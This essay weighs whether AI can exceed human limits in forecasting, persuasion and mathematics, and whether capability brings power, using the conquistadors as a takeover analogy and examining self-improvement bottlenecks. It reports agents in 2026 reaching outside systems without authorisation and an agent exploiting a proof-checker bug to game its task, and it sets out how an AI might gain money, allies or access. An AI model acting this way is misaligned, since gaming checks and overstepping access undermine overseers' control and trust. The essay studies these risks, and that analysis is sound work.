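Scott Alexander's point about evolution and the savannah is part of a longer argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which he wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason to place the floor at the human level, and they doubt that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, and methods improve over time. They suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits for the limit in 1980, individual superforecasters (the unusually accurate people identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. They compare calling today's best the limit to watching the fastest human runner and concluding that nothing can move faster.

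They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left in it.

The history shows that people have repeatedly been wrong about where the ceiling is. It doesn't show how far above us the ceiling is now, because records can keep falling by ever smaller amounts, as they do in many sports. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this history, because the gains all came from training, teamwork and software, which they say make up human ability.

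Past gains were large, though. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Ordinary forecasters were thus far above the floor on forecasting error. AI systems could help settle whether superforecasters are too, because a system that clearly beat them would prove that the floor is lower than their error.

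### Has AI passed the best forecasters?

Until mid-2025, AI was clearly worse at forecasting than human professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests between bots and the professionals of Metaculus, a forecasting website. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 28.6) in the second quarter of 2025. Several papers had claimed that AI beat superforecasters, but they tested it on past events, and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

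The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem with ForecastBench, which collects forecasts before anyone knows the answers. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark combines "market" questions, taken from sites where people bet on or predict events, such as Polymarket, with "dataset" questions, which software generates from databases of things like share prices. When the institute opened the benchmark to outside entries, it noted that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

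Cowen's guess looks better. Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question after the scoring scale changed in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between the best models and the superforecasters was no longer statistically significant.

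Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single exercise in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have compared with later models, and it acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable every month. The objection is sound. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, and superforecasters working today would have better tools than they had in 2024.

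A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that ForecastBench's comparison was unfair to the models because it set one model's forecast against the median of many superforecasters. A median cancels out many individual errors, so it is harder to match than a typical superforecaster. It is also closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's "teams of humans", although the superforecasters do not discuss the questions with one another.

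The same data allow a harder comparison, with market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current price, so anyone can tie with the market by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked which forecasters had beaten the price by 11 August 2026. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems or simple baselines. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price. After Dominus allowed for the luck expected across 527 tests, none had beaten it. An AI called Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest.

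This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A market price combines the judgement of many people with money at stake, and by August neither machines nor experts had reliably improved on it. One explanation is that prices are already about as accurate as forecasts can be. Another is that the lead of the best systems is still too small to detect with the questions settled so far.

AI forecasters look stronger in contests. Metaculus holds a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions. In the spring of 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third. Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. When that contest ended on 5 September, AI systems were first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan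 Times.

Fifty questions are too few to rank close forecasters reliably. In the example above, someone who says 0.6 finishes ahead of the perfect forecaster, who says 0.7, about 22% of the time over fifty such elections. With hundreds of entrants, whoever comes first has almost certainly been lucky as well as good. Places can also move a lot, as when Preseen's bot fell from third in the spring to about 40th midway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. Still, three places in the top five are better evidence than a single win.

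Some of the AI systems have also made money. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. This is compatible with Dominus's finding, because a trader can choose the few prices that look most wrong, while a forecaster on ForecastBench has to answer every question. Alexander adds that a bot can check hundreds of markets a week, whereas a person might need hours for each. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat his gains because his AI had already taken the easy money. Accounts that grew also get more publicity than those that shrank.

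This evidence puts the best AI roughly level with the best individual forecasters and with the median of a group of them. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best systems scored about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the professionals, and that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month. In a later post, Alexander wrote that AI equalled or beat the top humans on standard questions.

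None of these results refutes the prediction. Matching people is not "meaningfully" outperforming them, no test compared AI with teams of professionals using simple tools, and many of the questions were about share prices or data centres rather than geopolitics. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. But their test was easier to pass, because AI would only have to beat superforecasters who had no AI help.

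AI would also reach parity with people if it were on its way to surpassing them. Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting a great test case, and says he has thought about it longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. If AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, that would suggest that people are near the limit of what the available information allows. If it keeps improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about forecasting and may be wrong about other skills. In July, Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. Narayanan and Kapoor's fullest defence of the prediction, in their guide, dates from 2025, before AI had reached parity.

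Telling the Future says AI caught up with human forecasters mainly because of the volume of research a machine can do. In half an hour, an AI can do analysis that would take the writer a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Human forecasters use their judgement partly as a substitute for work that would take too long. If that is right, speed is useful in forecasting after all, though more for reading than for calculating.

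There is also room above trained humans in speed and cost. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. In five minutes, for $8, it estimated 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. A team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A definition of superintelligence that counts only accuracy would not distinguish FutureSearch's system from the team, but one that counts speed, as Genewein and colleagues' does, would put the system far ahead.

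People probably still do better than AI at some kinds of forecast. A *conditional* forecast, for example, estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI was much worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander in 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters, though they expected gradual improvement. Governments most need help with conditional questions, so parity on standard questions overstates how well AI can replace expert advice.

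### Debaters, canvassers and a faster typist

Persuasion has no exact counterpart to the Brier floor. Its limit is how much a conversation can change the listener's views. Before 2026, nobody had compared AI with well-prepared experts on a large scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did so in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

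In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000, except for the random online workers, the best of whom earned £10 extra.

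| Persuaders | Preparation | Movement beyond the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week with the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 |
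| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models from several companies | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be chance. The AI beat them by 4.1 points in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, still 4.0 below the AI. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group of persuaders.

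The AI's lead came almost entirely from how much it could write. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. When the experimenters made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

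So debaters were not close to the limit of how much a text conversation can change someone's opinions. Human slowness also mattered a great deal in this task, which Narayanan and Kapoor had listed among those where people do nearly as well as possible. The AI said much more than a well-coached champion in the same time, though it did not argue better sentence for sentence.

That doesn't refute the prediction as they worded it. Teams and simple tools could help with slow typing. Six debaters who each wrote part of the reply could produce about 320 words in the time one now takes to write 54. Debaters could also keep a file of prepared answers, but the experimenters disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the human side. Nobody has tested such a team, so one might still match the AI.

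The participants also did not act against their own interests, since they gave up nothing by rating a policy more highly. The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether they would. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

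Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they would not accept such a test. Their essay discusses an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They point out that people often donate willingly, so an AI that obtains a donation has not necessarily persuaded anyone to do something bad for them. A proper test would involve getting people to do things they would regret, such as handing over their savings, which no ethics committee should allow in an experiment. Fraudsters do this, so there is a human standard, but it would be hard to compare an AI with it fairly.

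The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be chance. That left the AI only 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. There may be little room for any persuader to change someone's mind for a year with one conversation, though the experiments did not test repeated ones. They also covered only written conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues think that experienced salespeople, politicians, or people the listener already knows might do better than the persuaders they tested.

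Narayanan and Kapoor's literal prediction about self-interest still stands, partly because it is so hard to test. Their broader claim, that skilled people are essentially near the limit in persuasion, now looks doubtful for changing opinions in writing. They could reply that people guard their interests more carefully than their opinions, so there is less room to persuade them to act against those interests. That is plausible, but it is a claim about listeners and has little to do with the skill of trained persuaders.

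### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematics has neither of these limits. A proof is either correct or not, so chance doesn't set a minimum error rate, and a mathematician doesn't need to persuade anyone if a computer can check each step. Expert performance sets no ceiling, because solving an open problem goes beyond the best human result.

An ordinary exam can't measure this kind of headroom, because two systems that answer every question correctly both score 100%, even if one is more capable. Tests made of open problems avoid this difficulty. One example is Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, which is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of problems.

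Solving an open problem is ambiguous evidence of superhuman ability. Generations of mathematicians have failed to solve some open problems, but others remain open because hardly anyone has tried them. An AI that solves one of the neglected ones has done something new, but perhaps something a good mathematician could do in a month. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how much effort people had already put into each problem.

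The Millennium Problems are the clearest case of problems that have received heavy effort. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems, and for over a quarter of a century only one prize-winning solution appeared, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Astral Codex Ten cites this as an example of forecasters repeatedly underestimating AI. Telling the Future drops its earlier doubt that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge, because they have solved important open problems.

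A result in logic implies that mathematics will always have room above trained humans. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof. Suppose we could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length, which is impossible. So no such maximum can be calculated, and some short theorems have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime.

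This is weaker than it sounds, because the same result limits machines. Many of those proofs are too long for any computer to find, and nobody knows how many of the theorems would interest anyone. But the range between the longest argument a person can follow and the longest a machine could find is wide, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about irreducible error does not apply to it.

Much real work combines the two kinds of limit. A doctor estimating whether a patient will survive an operation is like the election forecaster, because a perfect reasoner with the same test results could do only a little better than a good specialist. A chemist looking for a new drug is more like a mathematician. The space of possible molecules is far too large for anyone to search, and the best drug found so far is weak evidence of how good the best possible one is.

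## Whether greater capability brings greater power

Suppose a company has built a machine that designs better drugs than any chemist, proves theorems that no mathematician could follow, and is as far ahead of people on virtually every other cognitive task. The machine meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but its power also depends on its access, its resources and what other people do. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay includes a chart of two ways in which rising capability might lead to loss of control. In one, greater capability brings greater power more or less automatically, while in the other, institutions decide how much power the AI gets. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks the chart captures the central disagreement.

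### What thinking cannot do

Some physical limits apply to any machine, however intelligent. Nothing travels faster than light, so a mind spread halfway round the Earth would need at least a fifteenth of a second to combine its thoughts. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But these limits are very loose. For example, a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle erase more than 10²⁹ bits a second, far more than any existing one does.

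Time is a tighter limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, so an AI has to wait for the result of any experiment it cannot simulate precisely enough. That includes many experiments on living things, the weather and whole economies. Building things also takes time, energy and materials. A superintelligent chip designer would still have to wait about three months for a factory to turn a silicon wafer into advanced chips, and years if it needed a new factory first.

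Missing information is a different kind of obstacle. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects very powerful AI soon, yet he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they got a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

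In chaotic systems, such as the weather or three bodies orbiting one another, even good data allows accurate prediction for only a short time. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold, which takes about 20 days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by another 20 days. Extending it by 20 more would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Better reasoning about the same measurements would add very little.

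These limits are hard to turn into a forecast. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list does not settle whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750. Curing ageing breaks no known law of physics, but nobody knows enough biology to say whether it would take 50 years of trials in people or one good idea and a short trial.

### Hard problems

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, thinks the debate has overlooked a limit within computing. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that people arguing about AI takeover assume the machine has godlike powers of calculation, then skip ahead to whether it could trick people or seize the power grid. Computer scientists can show that a machine with such powers of calculation is unlikely to exist.

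Their theory classifies problems by how many steps any program would need to solve them, no matter what computer runs it or how clever its author is. Adams's examples include finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Both are *NP-complete*, which roughly means that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one.

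Suppose the best method for solving a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second needs about one second to solve a problem with 60 parts. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 80 parts in the same time. Adams concludes that an ASI will be "boxed in" by hard problems, as people are. He suggests using such problems to build deliberate barriers, as cryptographers do when they design codes that nobody can break without solving one.

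The theory behind this is strong but incomplete, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems have no quick solution. Adams says that all serious researchers believe they have none. Nearly all do, but the eminent computer scientist Donald Knuth suspects the opposite. In 2026 AI systems produced what Genewein and colleagues call "candidate refutations" of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps needed to solve some of these problems must grow exponentially with their size. If one survives checking, some hard problems are easier than most experts thought, though they could still be hard.

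"Hard" here also describes the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well in practice with a small fraction of the computation the worst case requires. In 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter, which a method needing 2^85,900 steps could never have done. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts many shapes accurately, which suggests that real proteins are not the worst cases.

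The larger problem with Adams's argument is that hard problems are hard for people as well as machines. Even if neither can find the best route through a million cities, a machine could still find much better routes than people do. Seizing power also doesn't seem to require solving such problems. In 2015 hackers used stolen passwords to get into control systems in Ukraine and cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people. Codes built on hard problems give excellent protection, but only as long as nobody steals the key or persuades a clerk to hand it over.

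Adams also argues that no mathematical concept corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about its limits. But Legg and Hutter's score is such a concept, and there are theorems about it. Adams could fairly answer that the score isn't what people usually mean by intelligence. Either way, the dispute affects how we describe the machine more than what the machine could do.

### Planes and pilots

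Amodei asked in 2024 how much would change if people had an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He imagined millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought they would not transform the world in seconds or days, because they would have to build hardware and run experiments. But he thought they would add more than a little, since he could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

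To describe what lies between, Amodei borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else the task needs.

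A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let C be the amount of cognition that goes into some job and K the amount of everything else it needs, such as equipment, data, permission and waiting time. Suppose that output is

2KC / (K + C)

With K = 1 and C = 1, output is 1. Raising C to 10 increases output to only 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. Even with unlimited cognition, output never exceeds 2. More cognition adds less and less output because the job is short of something else, as with the pilots. Doubling K to 2 at that point would double output. If every job worked like this and people kept control of K, a superintelligence could at most double what we do now.

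The ceiling depends on K staying fixed. Suppose cognition can partly substitute for the other inputs, so that each unit of C also provides the equivalent of a tenth of a unit of K. A cleverer biologist, for instance, might replace some experiments with a good simulation.

| Cognition (C) | Output if K stays at 1 | Output if each unit of C also does a tenth of a unit of K's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
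| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 183 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit |

A firm could also use cognition to acquire more K. Suppose each firm spends a quarter of its output on K in each round, and a unit of K costs one unit of output. After ten rounds, an ordinary firm with C = 1 has about 4.4 units of K and an output of 1.6. A firm with unlimited cognition starts with only twice the ordinary firm's output, but its K grows by half every round. After ten rounds it has about 58 units of K and an output of 115, about 70 times the ordinary firm's.

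The formula is made up, and nobody has measured how cognition and other inputs combine across a whole economy, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, for most of what matters, K will stay scarce and under human control. Those who expect a takeover think that a system with enough C will acquire it.

Amodei takes a position between them. He thinks a shortage of other inputs will severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but that intelligence will increasingly "route around" every limit except the laws of physics. For example, a biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or redesign clinical trials to take less time.

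His evidence comes from biology, where he used to do research. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took some 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If half of progress came ten times as fast and the rest no faster, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. His estimates are guesses, though, and he mentions only cases in which a late idea turned out to be good. Biologists may have had many more ideas that they could not test any sooner.

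Amodei also lists constraints from people, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. He adds that an *aligned* AI, one whose aims fit those of the people it serves, would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get round such constraints. The other limits on his list, such as the speed at which cells grow, apply equally to malicious and benevolent AIs, but a law restrains only an AI that respects it or that somebody can stop. His belief in diminishing returns evidently does not reassure him, since he wrote in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the level of AI he had described in 2024 is the one that raises concerns for him about the future of civilisation.

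### Getting hold of the other inputs

People obtain most of what they need for a project by using their abilities, and a machine could do the same. If Anyone Builds It notes that human intelligence, for all its limitations, "put us on the moon". Our ancestors got from stone tools to rocket fuel by thinking, trading and organising, although it took them hundreds of thousands of years and a population that grew into the billions.

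The most obvious resource a very capable AI could obtain is money. It could do remote work, write software or trade, as some AI forecasting systems already do on prediction markets. It could then buy laboratory time, place factory orders and hire people to do what a program can't. One AI with a bank account is not much of a threat, but a million copies each earning a good engineer's salary would together have an income comparable to that of a very large company.

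A superintelligence could also try persuasion. In short written conversations, AI already changes strangers' opinions more than champion debaters do, though most of the effect fades within months. Getting someone to open a door is a different task, and human fraudsters do it every day.

The link between capability and access is most direct in computing, because intruders are kept out mostly by software, and finding faults in software is cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues list among the AI achievements of 2026 the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, that let somebody with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The AI also confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs. The effect on power is hard to predict because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and the balance depends on who uses it first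 and how fast people install the repairs.

During 2026, AI agents under test at more than one company also reached outside computer systems without authorisation, which is evidence that an AI can have access nobody decided to give it. None of the agents was a superintelligence, and the barriers around them were weaker than their developers believed. Genewein and colleagues think such behaviour is likely to recur whenever developers give groups of agents a goal, an automatic marking system and a lot of computing power, because the agents start looking for unusual methods when the ordinary ones fail. But the incidents don't show that an AI could keep its access once people noticed, or use it to gain lasting control of anything. The agents were running on their developers' computers, and they seem to have been trying to get better results on their tasks.

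Genewein and colleagues describe a smaller case that shows what resistance might look like. Researchers set up a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers concluded that the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the people in charge. External limits have to be enforced, and other AI systems might help with that if they don't collude.

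### Cortés and his allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) offered three cases from the early sixteenth century as evidence that a small advantage can bring great power. He was answering the assumption that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He warned that he was not a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlán, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city, killing many of his men. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers,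 captured its ruler in an ambush and governed through puppet rulers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, had seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. The Spaniards' guns were slow to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He suspects the rest was experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had invaded other countries before and their opponents had never met invaders like them. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more history, he described conquest as a diplomatic process. The invader wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight, so his force keeps growing. One commenter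 on the talk compared this to an epidemic, saying that once an advantage is big enough to spread, how far it spreads depends more on the size of the population than on the size of the advantage.

Historians object to the story of the 500. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Aztec empire would not have fallen without Native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans had kept the Aztecs out for decades, and they supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) adds that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. In late June 1521, after the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards, tens of thousands of the allies went home. Many came back in July,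 when the siege was going better. The idea of an astonishing victory against all odds comes from the conquistadors, who were promoting their own careers.

Kokotajlo's account already includes the allies, and his figures put the Spaniards at around 1% of the army, so the objections weaken the popular legend more than his conclusion. But they change what the case is evidence for, because the Spaniards joined a war that other people had reasons to fight, rather than overpowering an empire with a slightly better army. Those people could also leave, as they briefly did. The Tlaxcalans misjudged what they were joining. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires usually collected tribute and left local rulers in place, so Cortés's allies had no reason to expect the direct control that Spain later imposed. That control came slowly. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another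 26 years, and the Tlaxcalans kept some self-government for the rest of the century.

This makes the analogy more plausible in one respect. Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which had AI advisers that gradually became the real rulers. Such a takeover would not require robots to win a battle. The lesson of Tlaxcala would be that the danger comes from allies who think they are using the newcomer.

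In other respects it is weaker than Kokotajlo allows. After readers pointed out how many people smallpox had killed, he added that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. The caveat still looks right for whole empires. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war, and smallpox swept Mexico before the final siege. Albuquerque had no such help, but he wanted only the ports and had more support from home. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved. He had not counted them, so his examples don't show how often a small advantage is enough.

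It is also unclear how much intelligence contributed to the conquistadors' success, since Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas had the same kind of brain. If experience and circumstances made the difference, the cases show that power can grow from a small base, but not that superior thinking makes it grow. Kokotajlo replies that if the conquistadors won without any advantage in cunning, an AI that had one would need even less help. That is fair if the two situations are otherwise similar, but an AI starts on hardware that other people own and can switch off, and its opponents know about conquests like Cortés's.

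### Self-improvement and its bottlenecks

The conquistadors started with a fixed advantage and gained allies. An AI might also increase its advantage by improving itself. Scott Alexander thinks this possibility is central to the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the main limits lie outside the system, reply that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence. In the formula, an AI that rewrites its own code raises C but not K.

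They support this with examples of how hard K can be to change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it. They also observe that AI rarely speeds up the parts of a job that hold it back, since earlier waves of technology already sped up whatever was easy to speed up. The parts that remain slow are often held up by a regulation or some other outside constraint. In law, they say, faster work mostly means that both sides produce more of it.

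These examples concern the use of AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also covers building it, where the reply is strongest. AI research needs computing power, data and experiments, but it doesn't need a patient's consent or a change in the law for every new idea, and most of the experiments run on computers. Better design can also relieve one external bottleneck, the shortage of chips, at least until the algorithms approach whatever limit they have. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate they have been doing, a company that can't buy new chips can still do three times as much with the ones it has.

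Genewein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the problem that research tends to get harder. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. A company could run 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies after little more than a year. Genewein and colleagues concede that this holds only for the thinking part of research, since the extra copies would still need to run experiments.

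That concession supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Larger AI systems need larger experiments, and better chips need factories. Genewein and colleagues add a possible bottleneck that software can't easily remove. If future progress depends on new concepts that an AI must test against the physical world, its intelligence might grow only as fast as ordinary experimental science. Another possible bottleneck is feedback, because a system that improves itself needs some way to tell whether a change was an improvement. Above human level, there may be nobody able to check its work. The agents that exploited the proof checker learned to satisfy it without getting better at mathematics.

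In 2024 Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but he thought the same diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people imagine. Genewein and colleagues are less sure. They think self-improvement might fizzle out or accelerate sharply, and that there is no earlier case to extrapolate from. For almost every bottleneck they list, they also give something that might counteract it, and they regard the strength of each as an open question.

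The phrase "external bottlenecks" covers obstacles of very different strength. A shortage of chips slows the building of a more capable system, though better design can partly make up for it. The need for a licence to practise medicine limits only what people allow the system to do once it is built. If superintelligence means capability, only obstacles to building can prevent it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples are irrelevant. If it means power, their examples matter a great deal, but a capable system could then overcome the limits in ways other than better design, such as earning money, making allies or breaking into other people's computers.

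Narayanan and Kapoor answer that keeping AI under control does not look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough, even if nobody manages to give AI the right aims. Much of their optimism depends on AI staying close to people who use it, and this section has supposed that it does not. In that case, the outside limits would hold only as long as people maintained them. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or after an accident, as a possible bottleneck on the way to ASI, but they expect competition between companies and countries to work against it.
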